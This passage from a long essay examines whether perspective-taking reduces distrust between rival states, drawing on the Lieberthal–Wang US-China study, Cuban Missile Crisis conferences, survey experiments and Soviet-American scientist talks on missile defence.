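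Chinese weapons also look different from the two capitals. Wang lists advanced weaponry among the achievements that have given Beijing confidence. Lieberthal lists an anti-carrier missile, a stealth fighter and an aircraft carrier among the reasons American planners think China wants to keep U.S. forces out of the western Pacific.

An American could have guessed that Chinese officers dislike the flights, but would have been less likely to guess that they feel singled out when they compare their situation with Russia's. He might be more surprised by Wang's report that cynicism in China is so widespread that nobody would openly affirm that Americans believe what they say about human rights. Many Chinese see the issue as a tool of power politics. Lieberthal describes human rights as a fundamental American value and writes that violations make it politically difficult for Washington to take steps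 to build trust.

Comparing the two accounts, the authors conclude that each country sees more planning and coordination in the other's actions than there is. Americans suspect a grand strategy behind the foreign investments of China's state-owned companies, but the companies mostly make these decisions separately and for commercial reasons. Chinese elites typically assume that the US government, especially the CIA, sponsors American charities, churches and media that take an interest in China.

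Lieberthal gives the example of a Chinese stealth fighter that made its first test flight in January 2011, just as the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, arrived in Beijing to restart military talks. Many Americans took the timing as a direct insult, although their leaders did not know how well China's military coordinated such events with its civilian officials. A well-informed Chinese participant could explain this to them, but they might not believe him. Lieberthal says American leaders tend to dismiss Chinese officials who blame broken commitments on a lack of control at home.

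Describing one side's fear can also create fear on the other. Many Chinese believe that the United States, as the leading power, will try to hold China back. American leaders see this belief all over the Chinese media and worry that China sees any gain for one side as a loss for the other. Some officials conclude that it is prudent to assume China wants to weaken the United States. So a Chinese participant who honestly says he fears containment may strengthen an American's suspicion of China. The American needs to ask what the speaker thinks China should do about this fear before concluding that China wants to weaken the United States.

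Such accounts can also suggest something to negotiate about. The Brookings commentary *U.S., China Must Overcome Mutual Distrust* notes that Beijing finds the surveillance hostile and degrading, and asks whether China could change this by being more open about its military. In the terms used earlier, the flights are a position. If the American interest behind them is information, China might be able to meet some of that interest in another way.

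Both authors introduce their own side favourably. Wang begins by saying that Beijing has consistently wanted more trust and blames American policies, attitudes and misperceptions for the lack of it. Lieberthal begins by saying that distrust is not the dominant view among American decision makers. Both authors admit that it is hard to distinguish what leaders really think from what they have to say. Neither had to restate the other's chapter to its author's satisfaction, so the study does not test how well each understood what he read.

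Some readers doubted that misunderstanding was the main problem. Yaping Wang (2012), in *Is U.S.-China Distrust Inevitable?*, suggests that the distrust may come from fundamental disagreements over political institutions, values and geostrategic interests. Lieberthal and Wang Jisi also name different political traditions and values as one source of distrust, but they consider it unlikely to change much and recommend working on the other sources.

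Another reader took the study as support for being more wary. The Washington Examiner's *Be Unashamedly Wary of China's Rise* treats Lieberthal's chapter as the part that matters and welcomes it as a sign that the American establishment now accepts that the Chinese think in zero-sum terms. A workshop facilitator could have asked this reader to summarise Wang's chapter before commenting on Lieberthal's, but nobody can ask that of people who read a published report on their own.

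### What former officials learned about the Cuban Missile Crisis

Between 1987 and 1992, veterans of the Cuban Missile Crisis met several times to compare what they had believed in October 1962. James Blight, a psychologist at Harvard, used a method called "critical oral history", which brings former decision makers together with scholars and documents from the period.

American advisers and scholars met first, in Florida in 1987, and three Soviets joined them in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that October. Garthoff, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, recalls that the Cambridge meeting produced some new information but mattered most as the start of a dialogue. A meeting in Moscow in January 1989 included American, Soviet and Cuban officials for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Participants Meet in Moscow*. Fidel Castro attended the conference in Havana in January 1992.

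Participants in the Moscow meeting disagreed about whether the United States had planned to invade Cuba. According to JFK Library's *13 Days*, Nikita Khrushchev expected an invasion before the end of 1962. He hoped that Soviet missiles would deter it and show that his country could compete with American missile power. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, denied at the meeting that Washington had any such plans. *Gaps in the Cuban Missile Crisis Story* (1989), by a former Kennedy aide who took part, asserts that the administration was planning to invade.

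American documents made the Soviet and Cuban fear of an invasion easier to understand. In April 1961, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA had failed in a landing at the Bay of Pigs. That November, Kennedy authorised Operation Mongoose, a covert programme against Castro's government, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared plans for operations up to and including invasion. Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) prints part of a March 1962 report to the Joint Chiefs on possible pretexts for invading. One idea was to use harassment and deception to convince the Cubans that an invasion was imminent, in the hope of provoking them. This was a proposal, and Kennedy had not decided to invade, but Cubans who expected an invasion would have believed what the planners wanted them to believe.

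McNamara continued to deny that the United States had intended to invade Cuba. In a 2001 speech in Moscow (Carnegie Endowment, 2001), he told his hosts that their leaders and Castro had believed an invasion was coming, and added, "Your error." He was just as blunt about the American mistake of assuming that the Soviets would never send nuclear warheads outside their own country.

In his remark about the invasion, McNamara states the other side's belief but gives no reasons for it. Rapoport's second step would require him to say when such a fear would be sound. It would be sound for people who had seen a failed landing, sabotage and military exercises near their coast. McNamara could accept this and still deny that Kennedy meant to invade, because officials in Havana and Moscow had to judge Kennedy's intentions from what they could see.

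Participants at the conferences learned some things that no one could have guessed. On 27 October 1962 the CIA did not believe that the nuclear warheads for the missiles had reached Cuba. The Joint Chiefs recommended an air strike for the following Monday, with an invasion a week later, and most of Kennedy's civilian advisers agreed. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov revealed in Havana almost thirty years later that 162 warheads had arrived before the American naval blockade began. Some were for short-range rockets that Soviet troops could have fired at an invading force (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

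McNamara then asked Castro whether he would have recommended using these weapons. Castro replied that he had been certain an invasion would lead to nuclear war, and that he would have agreed to their use even though Cuba would have disappeared.

The Americans had also misjudged how Moscow would react to an attack. Most advisers who favoured attacking expected no military response, because American forces were so much stronger in the Caribbean. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara says that Soviets he spoke to between 1987 and 1992 told him Moscow would almost surely have responded with force, perhaps against Berlin or the American missiles in Turkey. They included the sons of Khrushchev and of Anastas Mikoyan, another Soviet leader. Neither son was making policy in 1962, so this is weaker evidence than an order or war plan from the time.

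As in Lieberthal and Wang's study, people had assumed too much coordination. On 27 October, a Soviet commander in Cuba allowed Soviet forces there to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, at the urging of the Cubans and against Khrushchev's orders. Khrushchev expected Washington to see it as a deliberate escalation. McNamara later admitted that Kennedy's advisers had given little thought to differences between Moscow and Havana.

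The first two conferences also left out the Cubans. In *Fidel Castro, Glasnost, and the Caribbean Crisis*, the Soviet participant Shakhnazarov (1995) recalls telling Castro about the discussions with the Americans and asking whether Cubans should take part. An American who wants to know how a move looked to the other side may need to ask more than one government.

These conferences had advantages that a workshop on a current dispute lacks. The crisis was over, so nobody was bargaining over it, and participants could check some memories against documents. But they also had reputations to protect and had lived through 25 years of later events. The former Kennedy aide complained that some participants in Moscow judged 1962 by the friendlier climate of 1989. A shared wish for better relations could have led them to describe everyone's motives as more defensive than they were. Khrushchev had offensive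 as well as defensive reasons for sending the missiles, as Jervis's account of the Soviet decision showed.

### Understanding a rival without excusing it

The American psychologist Ralph White used the term "realistic empathy" for an accurate understanding of what an opponent thinks and feels. He distinguished it from sympathy, because a person can understand an opponent without sharing his feelings or agreeing with him. It is realistic in that it includes any hostility and ambition the opponent really has.

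Kennedy had an adviser with this skill, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally. By 27 October Kennedy had received two letters from Khrushchev. In the first, he offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. In the second, which he made public, he also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought Khrushchev could not retreat from a public demand. Thompson disagreed and suggested answering the first letter. He argued that the important thing for Khrushchev was to be able to say he had saved Cuba by stopping an invasion.

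McNamara believed that this advice, and the empathy behind it, helped prevent a war. He probably gives it too much credit. Kennedy also privately promised to take American missiles out of Turkey, and Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, attributes the outcome partly to a last-minute compromise and good luck. But Thompson's advice still shows what White meant, because Thompson used what he knew about Khrushchev to help get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba without approving of them.

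Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for the ability to see that fear may lie behind another state's military behaviour and the willingness to respond to that possibility. Jackson's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* quotes their definition, which includes "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". An adviser can predict a rival's next move without considering that role, but Booth and Wheeler want him to ask what his own government did to alarm the rival.

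Van Jackson, who worked in the Pentagon under Obama, turns the idea into questions for American officials. Before announcing a military exercise, an arms sale or an economic restriction, he says, they should ask how it makes Americans safer and how it feeds into China's "distorted view" of American intentions. When China does something they dislike, they should ask how far it is responding to the United States. These questions are useful, but by calling China's view "distorted", Jackson assumes it is wrong, whereas an official who followed Rapoport would first ask when it might be right.

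The sensibility does not require assuming that the rival is harmless. Jackson wonders whether either China or the United States has purely defensive intentions. He also says that, except in the North Korean nuclear crisis of 2017, none of the policies he worked on followed his advice.

Such advice is hard to give partly because colleagues may hear an explanation as an excuse. According to Jackson, hawks in both capitals compete to take the harder line, and nobody wants to look weak or naive about the enemy. An American official who explains why the surveillance flights frighten Chinese officers may sound as though he wants to end the flights.

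Explaining an action is different from justifying it. Soviet leaders may have sincerely feared an invasion of Cuba, and they had grounds for that fear. An American could accept both points and still think the Soviets were wrong to send nuclear missiles there secretly while their officials assured Washington that there were none.

This answer is correct but does not remove the difficulty. If McNamara had said that the fear of invasion was reasonable, he would have admitted that his own government helped to cause the crisis. Participants know that explanations often shift some of the blame, so they have a reason to resist even an accurate one.

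The risk also depends on the exercise. Perspective-taking can be done in a private memo. In perspective-giving, participants speak only for their own side, so Wang never had to defend American policy, and Lieberthal never had to defend Chinese policy. Role reversal exposes people most, because they have to make the opponent's case well enough to satisfy the opponent. An American who argued the Chinese case against chip controls could face awkward questions in Congress if someone quoted him without explaining the exercise.

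Asking for this can also be unfair. *Rogerian argument* reports that scholars consider the approach less suitable where one party is violent or far more powerful than the other. Someone who already lives with a stronger party's decisions may not want to spend a workshop explaining why those decisions make sense.

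## Does taking a rival's perspective lower the sense of threat?

When researchers asked members of the Chinese and American publics to take the other side's perspective, Americans became more conciliatory, but Chinese respondents became more willing to escalate. The Chinese result contradicts what people who recommend perspective-taking usually expect, which is that it will calm rivals. They would expect an American who realizes that his own country's patrols frighten Chinese officers, for example, to be slower to see a Chinese patrol as aggression.

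### Surveys in China and the United States

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. They used two hypothetical confrontations, one in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. They collected the data in 2016, according to Abbe's *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a US Army War College monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other.

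They first checked whether ordinary people think in the way the security dilemma requires, and found that both publics did. Americans and Chinese each attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. The pattern was stronger in China, where respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

The researchers induced perspective-taking by asking respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before giving their own views. This made Americans more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate in response, because they saw the American step as a sign of weakness.

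The instruction may explain why the results went in opposite directions. People have to imagine the rival's thoughts without any information about them, so they rely on what they already believe. Someone who thinks Washington is determined to hold China back will imagine an American admiral with that aim. If the admiral then withdraws his ships, that person will probably infer that he could not hold his position and that this is a good time to apply pressure. The researchers conclude in their abstract that perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

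American opinion of China has changed since 2016. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and 71 percent still had an unfavourable view in 2026, down from 2023. Abbe suspects that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese respondents. Repeating the experiment would test this.

By contrast, the September 2025 version of *Patriotism or Pressure*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that perspective-taking reduces the preference for escalation. It uses replication data from surveys and experiments in both countries, and also reports that nationalism predicts hawkish views more consistently. The peer-reviewed result deserves more weight for now, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the Chinese backfire as settled.

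Perspective-taking also moved Americans towards cooperation in a larger experiment. Casler and Groves (2021), in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, surveyed 4,788 people in the United States and asked some of them to take the perspective of the political leader of China or India. Respondents then said how far they would support a treaty requiring the United States to cut carbon emissions, or to stop developing and producing tactical nuclear weapons. Perspective-taking raised support modestly, mostly among people with weak party loyalties. The treaty would bind several countries and respondents faced no crisis, so they may have found it easier to imagine a foreign leader who wanted something reasonable.

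Teaching people about the security dilemma does not seem to be a substitute for taking a rival's perspective. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to soften the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, so a short lecture on the security dilemma at the start of a workshop is unlikely to reduce it much.

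### Why effort does not guarantee accuracy

Chinese respondents may have tried hard to see the American point of view but got it wrong. The 2016 surveys cannot show this, because they measured what people wanted to do after the exercise and had no way to score their guesses about the American view. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, designed an experiment that could test this explanation.

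She recruited 839 people in the United States, after a pilot with 297, and assigned each person either climate change or illegal immigration. Half described why they themselves saw the issue as dangerous and rated nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, and ten emotions. The other half answered the same questions as they thought "people who are concerned" about the issue would.

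Landau-Wells needed a way to score the guesses that allowed for worried people worrying about different things. She took everyone in the first group who was at least moderately concerned and used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to condense each person's nine ratings into three scores, which she treated as a point in three-dimensional space. She then drew a boundary around those points, leaving out extreme outliers. A guess inside the boundary counted as accurate, because a real worried person could plausibly have given that answer. For comparison, she generated 500 samples of random answers to show how well someone would do by guessing at random.

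On average, people did better than random answers, but only because of those who considered the issue as dangerous as the worried group did. Among people who did not see at least a moderate danger, guesses fell inside the boundary less often than random answers, though their wrong guesses were closer to it than random wrong guesses. Landau-Wells infers that these people were trying to understand the others but had a mistaken picture of them.

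Agreement about the danger predicted accuracy better than party or ideology did, so shared politics did not explain the result. Thinking first about how the worried people felt did not help either, although many scholars of international relations recommend paying attention to emotion to understand another person's reasoning.

Everyone in this experiment lived in the same country, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Someone guessing at a foreign rival's fears has less information, and the rival may want to mislead him. If the finding also holds between rivals, an American who thinks Chinese talk of containment is propaganda will be bad at guessing what a Chinese colleague expects containment to do to China. A participant who does not believe that people could lose control of AI systems will also be bad at guessing the fears of a colleague who does. Workshops tend to bring together people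 who disagree about which dangers are real, and their guesses are the least reliable.

*Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments that tested accuracy on simpler tasks. Participants had to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, or predict a spouse's preferences. The researchers told some of them to adopt the other person's perspective. Most people asked beforehand expected this instruction to help, but it had no consistent benefit. Overall, it slightly reduced accuracy, and it sometimes made people more confident. It did lead them to rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

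In the last experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining his perspective did not. Eyal and her colleagues call such conversation "getting" perspective, as opposed to taking it. Abbe reaches a similar conclusion for military and intelligence staff. She thinks they should practise "perspective seeking", which means looking for information that could prove their assumptions wrong.

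This is the best experimental argument for holding a workshop, since a planner can guess alone but has to meet someone to ask. However, asking improves accuracy only to the extent that the answers are honest. A husband has little reason to mislead his wife about which activities he enjoys, while a participant from a rival state may have been told what to leave out.

If nobody corrects participants' guesses about the other side's perspective, they may become more confident without being better informed, so the organisers should have the other side respond before the session ends.

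### Seeing the rival's interests and using them against him

Even an accurate picture of a rival can serve hostile purposes. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), Adam Galinsky and colleagues compared negotiators who thought about the other person's interests and purposes with negotiators who imagined the other person's feelings, which the researchers called empathy.

One of their three studies used the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the seller would accept, so no deal on price alone was possible. But the seller would need a job later, and the buyer would need people to manage his stations. A pair who discovered this could agree on a lower price plus a job. When the buyer was told to think about the seller's interests, 76 percent of pairs reached a deal, compared with 54 percent when he was told to think about the seller's feelings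 and 39 percent when he was given neither instruction.

This result supports the distinction between positions and interests, because a price that looked final turned out to be negotiable once someone understood the reason for it. Across the three studies, negotiators who focused on feelings did worse and sometimes gave up part of their own profit.

Later research is less encouraging. Abbe describes a 2018 meta-analysis by Natalie Longmire and David Harrison of studies in which people had both shared and opposing interests. Perspective-taking usually benefited the person who did it, but it benefited both sides only when they saw the task as collaborative. Most participants were North American and European students and working adults.

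In one experiment in that meta-analysis, Canadians played a multi-round simulation of an arms race against an "enemy" and were told to maximise their own gains. Individuals who were good at taking the other's perspective won more for themselves, and pairs in which both players were good at it achieved larger joint gains and more peaceful outcomes. Empathy, by contrast, was associated with individual losses, and pairs high in empathy had fewer peaceful outcomes. The experiment suggests that perspective-taking is more useful when both sides do it, as Kelman required by having each side summarise the other's needs and fears.

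When people are competing, taking the other side's perspective can also make them act more selfishly. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (2006), Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman studied groups dividing a shared resource. Participants who considered what the other members were thinking said it would be fair to take less than they would otherwise have claimed, but they actually took more. Thinking about the others had led them to expect selfishness, and they acted first to protect themselves. Epley and his colleagues call this "reactive egoism" and found that it was weaker when the situation was cooperative.

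In experiments by Jason Pierce and colleagues (2013), people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie to him, and even to deceive in unrelated matters. Pierce calls perspective-taking a "relational amplifier" because it strengthens whatever relationship is already there. Researchers in China's Zhejiang province saw the same pattern when students decided how much money to send to a partner. After perspective-taking, students sent more if the game was cooperative and less if it was competitive.

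These experiments make the Chinese reaction in the 2016 surveys look less specific to China, because Western students also became more defensive after thinking about a competitor's motives. If Pierce is right, the reaction depends on whether people already see the other side as an opponent, and Chinese respondents in 2016 did so more than Americans.

Kelman's rules were a reasonable way to deal with this risk, although he devised them long before most of these experiments. He banned bargaining and asked participants to analyse the conflict as a shared problem, which brings a workshop closer to the cooperative versions of the games. Students in a laboratory will accept an experimenter's word that they are partners, but specialists from rival states know that their governments are still competing. It is an open question how much the rules of a meeting can make them forget this.

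### Who gains from speaking and who from listening

So far the experiments have mostly involved one person imagining another's perspective. Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe tested an actual exchange in *The Power of Being Heard* (2012). They paired Mexican immigrants with white Americans in Arizona, and Palestinians with Israelis, and connected each pair by video and text. One person wrote about the difficulties of life in their society, and the other had to summarise the statement accurately.

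Bruneau and Saxe call the second task "perspective-taking", but the listener works from the speaker's own words rather than imagining the speaker's view. The task is closer to the summary in Kelman's second phase and to the first step of role reversal.

Mexican immigrants and Palestinians warmed towards the other group more after speaking, while White Americans and Israelis warmed more after listening and summarising. The researchers suggest that power explains the difference, because the stronger group is used to being heard but seldom listens to the weaker one. Some Palestinians also wrote on the same topic without any Israeli to read it, and this had no effect on their attitudes, so expressing a complaint apparently helped only when someone from the other side received it.

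The exchange was brief, and Bruneau and Saxe measured attitudes towards a group, not estimates of what a government intends to do. A Palestinian can come to like Israelis better and still expect the same policies from the Israeli army. The four groups also differ in many ways besides power, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

In a US-China workshop, Chinese participants probably have more to gain from being heard on chip controls, where the United States sets the terms, and American participants more to learn from summarising what they hear. The reverse might be true on an issue where China controls something Americans need. Both sides should speak and listen on every issue, as Kelman required, because a workshop where only one side had to listen would soon look like a tribunal. But organisers can give the first and longest speaking turn to the side more affected by the other's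 decisions.

### American and Chinese habits of thought

Americans and Chinese may bring different habits to these exercises. Abbe argues that Americans tend to be egocentric and assume that others see what they see, while people in East Asian cultures shift more easily to another person's viewpoint.

Her clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar (2007) with Chinese students and Americans who were not of Asian descent. A "director" asked each participant to move objects in a grid, some of which the director could not see. When two objects fitted his description, the participant had to realise that he meant the one he could see. Of the Americans, 65 percent asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at least once, and the group failed to allow fully for the director's view in 24 percent of trials. Only one Chinese participant made such an error, and only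 once.

Other results fit the contrast less well. A similar experiment with British and Taiwanese adults found much the same biases in both groups. In another study, East Asians living in the United States judged their friends' emotions more accurately than European Americans did, but judged strangers' emotions less accurately. Abbe also pools studies of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean participants, though she acknowledges that these countries differ.

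Tracking which objects a director can see is also very different from judging what a rival government intends. In the grid, participants have all the information they need. The 2016 surveys suggest that skill at the first task may not help much with the second, since perspective-taking made Chinese respondents more hostile. Abbe warns that perspective-taking may do more harm than good when trust is already low.

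Abbe raises another difficulty in preparing participants. In one study, American and British students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values, when the two groups' values were quite similar. Americans who were first prompted to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student made more accurate estimates. A briefing on "how the Chinese think" could therefore make Americans less accurate if it dwells on differences. Abbe still wants the US government to teach its staff about Chinese culture, but she says the teaching should also cover similarities.

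Choosing a facilitator may also be difficult. In a study of conflict management by Jeanne Ho-ying Fu and colleagues (2007), people with a strong desire for quick and definite answers followed their own culture's preferences. Among them, Americans wanted a neutral third party, and Chinese participants wanted someone they already knew. Fatigue and time pressure increase this desire for answers in anyone. A neutral panel like Kelman's might therefore reassure American participants more than Chinese ones. Two facilitators, each already known to one delegation, could be a sensible compromise.

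For the exercise itself, Abbe recommends a technique that the US Army taught at Fort Leavenworth until 2020, called the "four ways of seeing":

| | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **As Americans see them** | How we see ourselves | How we see them |
| **As Chinese see them** | How they see us | How they see themselves |

The table is written from the point of view of an American, who has to guess the whole bottom row if he works alone. In a workshop, Chinese participants could fill in the same four boxes from their side. The two groups could then compare answers, and each would learn the other's perspective instead of having to imagine it.

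### Do experts and officials behave like survey respondents?

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or a member of the public. Participants in a serious workshop know far more about the other country, and some have spent years dealing with its officials.

Officials' expertise may protect them from the backfire less than one would hope. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) combined 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public. He concludes that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their political attitudes come from what kinds of people belong to the elite rather than from their knowledge of the subject. It is therefore risky to assume that officials would be immune to the backfire, but the study does not show that they would suffer from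 it, because an average over many kinds of experiment is weak evidence about perspective-taking in particular.

Putting people in a group does not remove their biases either. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues ran three large group experiments on tendencies that push people towards conflict, such as dismissing a proposal because the adversary made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. However, a workshop adds correction from the rival side, which these groups did not have.

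Experts can also be wrong about their own country. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026) compares surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues found that the elites consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. An American participant who says that voters would never accept an agreement with China may sincerely believe it and be mistaken. Facilitators could bring polling data to the opening session on the mood in each society.

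Unlike survey respondents, professionals also have to consider their careers. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Opinions varied more than talk of a Washington consensus suggests, but many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter reported professional pressure. An expert may take a Chinese fear seriously but not say so in front of American colleagues who could affect his next job. An anonymous questionnaire would not reveal this problem, and a confidential workshop only partly solves it, because those colleagues are in the room.

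The most encouraging evidence about officials comes from Baker's (2019) interviews with former American officials about relations with Iran. In *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*, he argues that key officials developed particular capacities for empathy that played an important and unrecognised part in reducing tension between the two countries. Interviews cannot show what would have happened without those capacities, and former officials have reason to remember themselves as perceptive. But these officials dealt with a real adversary who could respond, whereas survey respondents have to imagine one from a prompt.

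## What did Soviet and American scientists learn about each other's fears of missile defence?

Soviet and American scientists met privately, with long interruptions, from 1964 until the late 1980s to discuss anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some of them argued with the same opponents for years and, unlike participants in a laboratory experiment, could take what they heard to their own leaders. Scholars still disagree about how much these talks contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting ABMs and the 1987 arms cuts.

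Part of the disagreement comes from treating three events as one, although each can happen without the others: a participant discloses a fear, scientists change their minds about what a weapon can do, and a government changes its policy.

### Why a shield can frighten

A missile shield can only destroy missiles, so the country that builds one may think nobody has reason to object. A rival that relies on retaliation to deter an attack will disagree. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100.

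| | The rival attacks first | The rival retaliates after a surprise attack has destroyed 900 of its missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles it launches | 1,000 | 100 |
| Missiles the shield stops | 100 | 100 |
| Missiles that get through | 900 | 0 |

The shield barely helps against a full attack, but it could stop all the missiles the rival has left after a surprise attack by the shield's owner. The rival may therefore suspect that the owner is preparing to strike first. It can respond by building more missiles, so that enough survive to overwhelm the shield. It can also plan to fire its missiles early in a crisis, before they are destroyed. If both countries have shields, both have this reason to fire first.

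American scientists who opposed missile defence also thought it would not work, because an attacker could overwhelm it with extra warheads or cheap decoys. A rival could still have reason to fear it, because a government cannot know in advance how well the other side's defences will perform, and a cautious one will plan for the possibility that they work.

### The Pugwash meetings

The Pugwash Conferences take their name from the village in Nova Scotia where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who joined later talks, thinks participants in such meetings could explore ideas that government agencies avoided for fear of limiting their options.

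According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that anti-ballistic missiles would fail against a determined adversary and set off a race between offence and defence. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit these missiles.

The Soviet scientists first saw missile defence in moral terms. In Spencer's (1994) interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, a founder of the Pugwash conferences, summed up their view as "We want to defend our people." At a meeting in India, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who was close to the government, argued that his country should develop missile defences. Jack Ruina, an American engineer, argued against this, but Rotblat did not think Millionshchikov was convinced.

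When they met again in Venice, Millionshchikov asked for more detail about how Soviet defences would affect the arms race. Rotblat concluded that Millionshchikov had taken the American arguments to Soviet generals and come back for better ones. "In Russia he took our position," Rotblat said. "In our meeting, he took their position!" A little later, Millionshchikov accepted the American view completely.

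Rotblat was not present when Millionshchikov spoke to the generals, and he was recalling these events about thirty years later. He thought the meeting in India took place in 1965, but Millionshchikov had already voiced his objections in January 1964. Two Americans who knew Millionshchikov also believed that he changed his mind, but they thought he had done so by the end of 1964, after smaller informal meetings.

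The American argument was partly about physics and partly perspective-giving, because the Americans explained how a Soviet shield would look from Washington and how their government would respond. The Soviet scientists disclosed less. Any government would say it wanted to defend its people, so a listener could learn little from that statement about what Soviet leaders thought the United States might do to them.

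Soviet policy did not change at this stage. The Soviet Union had already begun to build an ABM system around Moscow, and its leaders had already heard the American proposal from a US official. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about a lunch on 16 January 1964 with William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster suggested that both countries give up building major ABM systems, and estimated that such a system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

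Many people in Moscow found the idea of limiting missile defence hard to take seriously. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, recalls an older man asking him, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence. But in March 1966, Moscow told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about limiting ABMs, provided that the agreement also limited offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two. Soviet leaders continued to oppose ABM limits in public, so this change did not show in their speeches.

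### Kosygin's objections in 1967

In 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, twice explained in private why he disliked the American proposal. He first did so in London in February, to the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. A British diplomat later let an American official take notes from the record of the conversation. The covering letter to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) calls it the best insight so far into how Soviet leaders saw the issue.

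Brown asked for a mutual understanding to halt ABM development. Kosygin said he fully understood the view that defences on one side lead the other to build more offensive weapons. He also said he did not want to develop ABMs, because they were very costly. But he rejected the proposal, accusing the Americans of a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way" and predicting that governments would spend any money saved on defences to build offensive missiles. He wanted a programme for giving up all nuclear weapons.

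Kosygin could state the American argument accurately, as Rapoport's first step requires, but he still disagreed with it. His demand for complete nuclear disarmament was a familiar Soviet position. His prediction about spending is more revealing, because it suggests he feared that a ban on ABMs would leave his country facing more American missiles with no protection against them.

Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson in June at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* summarised their exchanges for the American government. Over lunch on the first day, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him speaking to "a bemused Kosygin". Kosygin said he would agree if McNamara considered both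 kinds, and McNamara replied that this was what he was proposing.

Johnson repeated the offer that afternoon, and Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later, Kosygin objected again that the Americans wanted to discuss "defensive systems only", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

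Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, who had advised Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis, was puzzled. He thought the Soviet leaders must have misunderstood what Washington wanted, because it was not trying to freeze an advantage, and he wondered whether they were worried about China. The United States then had the larger missile force, so a ban on defences alone would have stopped the Soviet Union's larger missile defence effort and left the Americans ahead in offensive weapons.

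A limit on both kinds of weapon could have met this concern. The Soviet Union had suggested one in March 1966, and the Americans were now offering it, but Kosygin was still answering their earlier proposal. He may have misunderstood the new offer, and the misunderstanding may have suited him, since he wanted to deal with the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East before discussing arms.

### The Moscow meeting of December 1967

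With official talks stalled, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, a smaller group of scientists that had grown out of Pugwash, arranged to meet in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side. A US intelligence report, *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), recorded that Millionshchikov had invited the Americans in October to discuss arms control, particularly the ABM race. The Americans heard that Kosygin had approved the idea.

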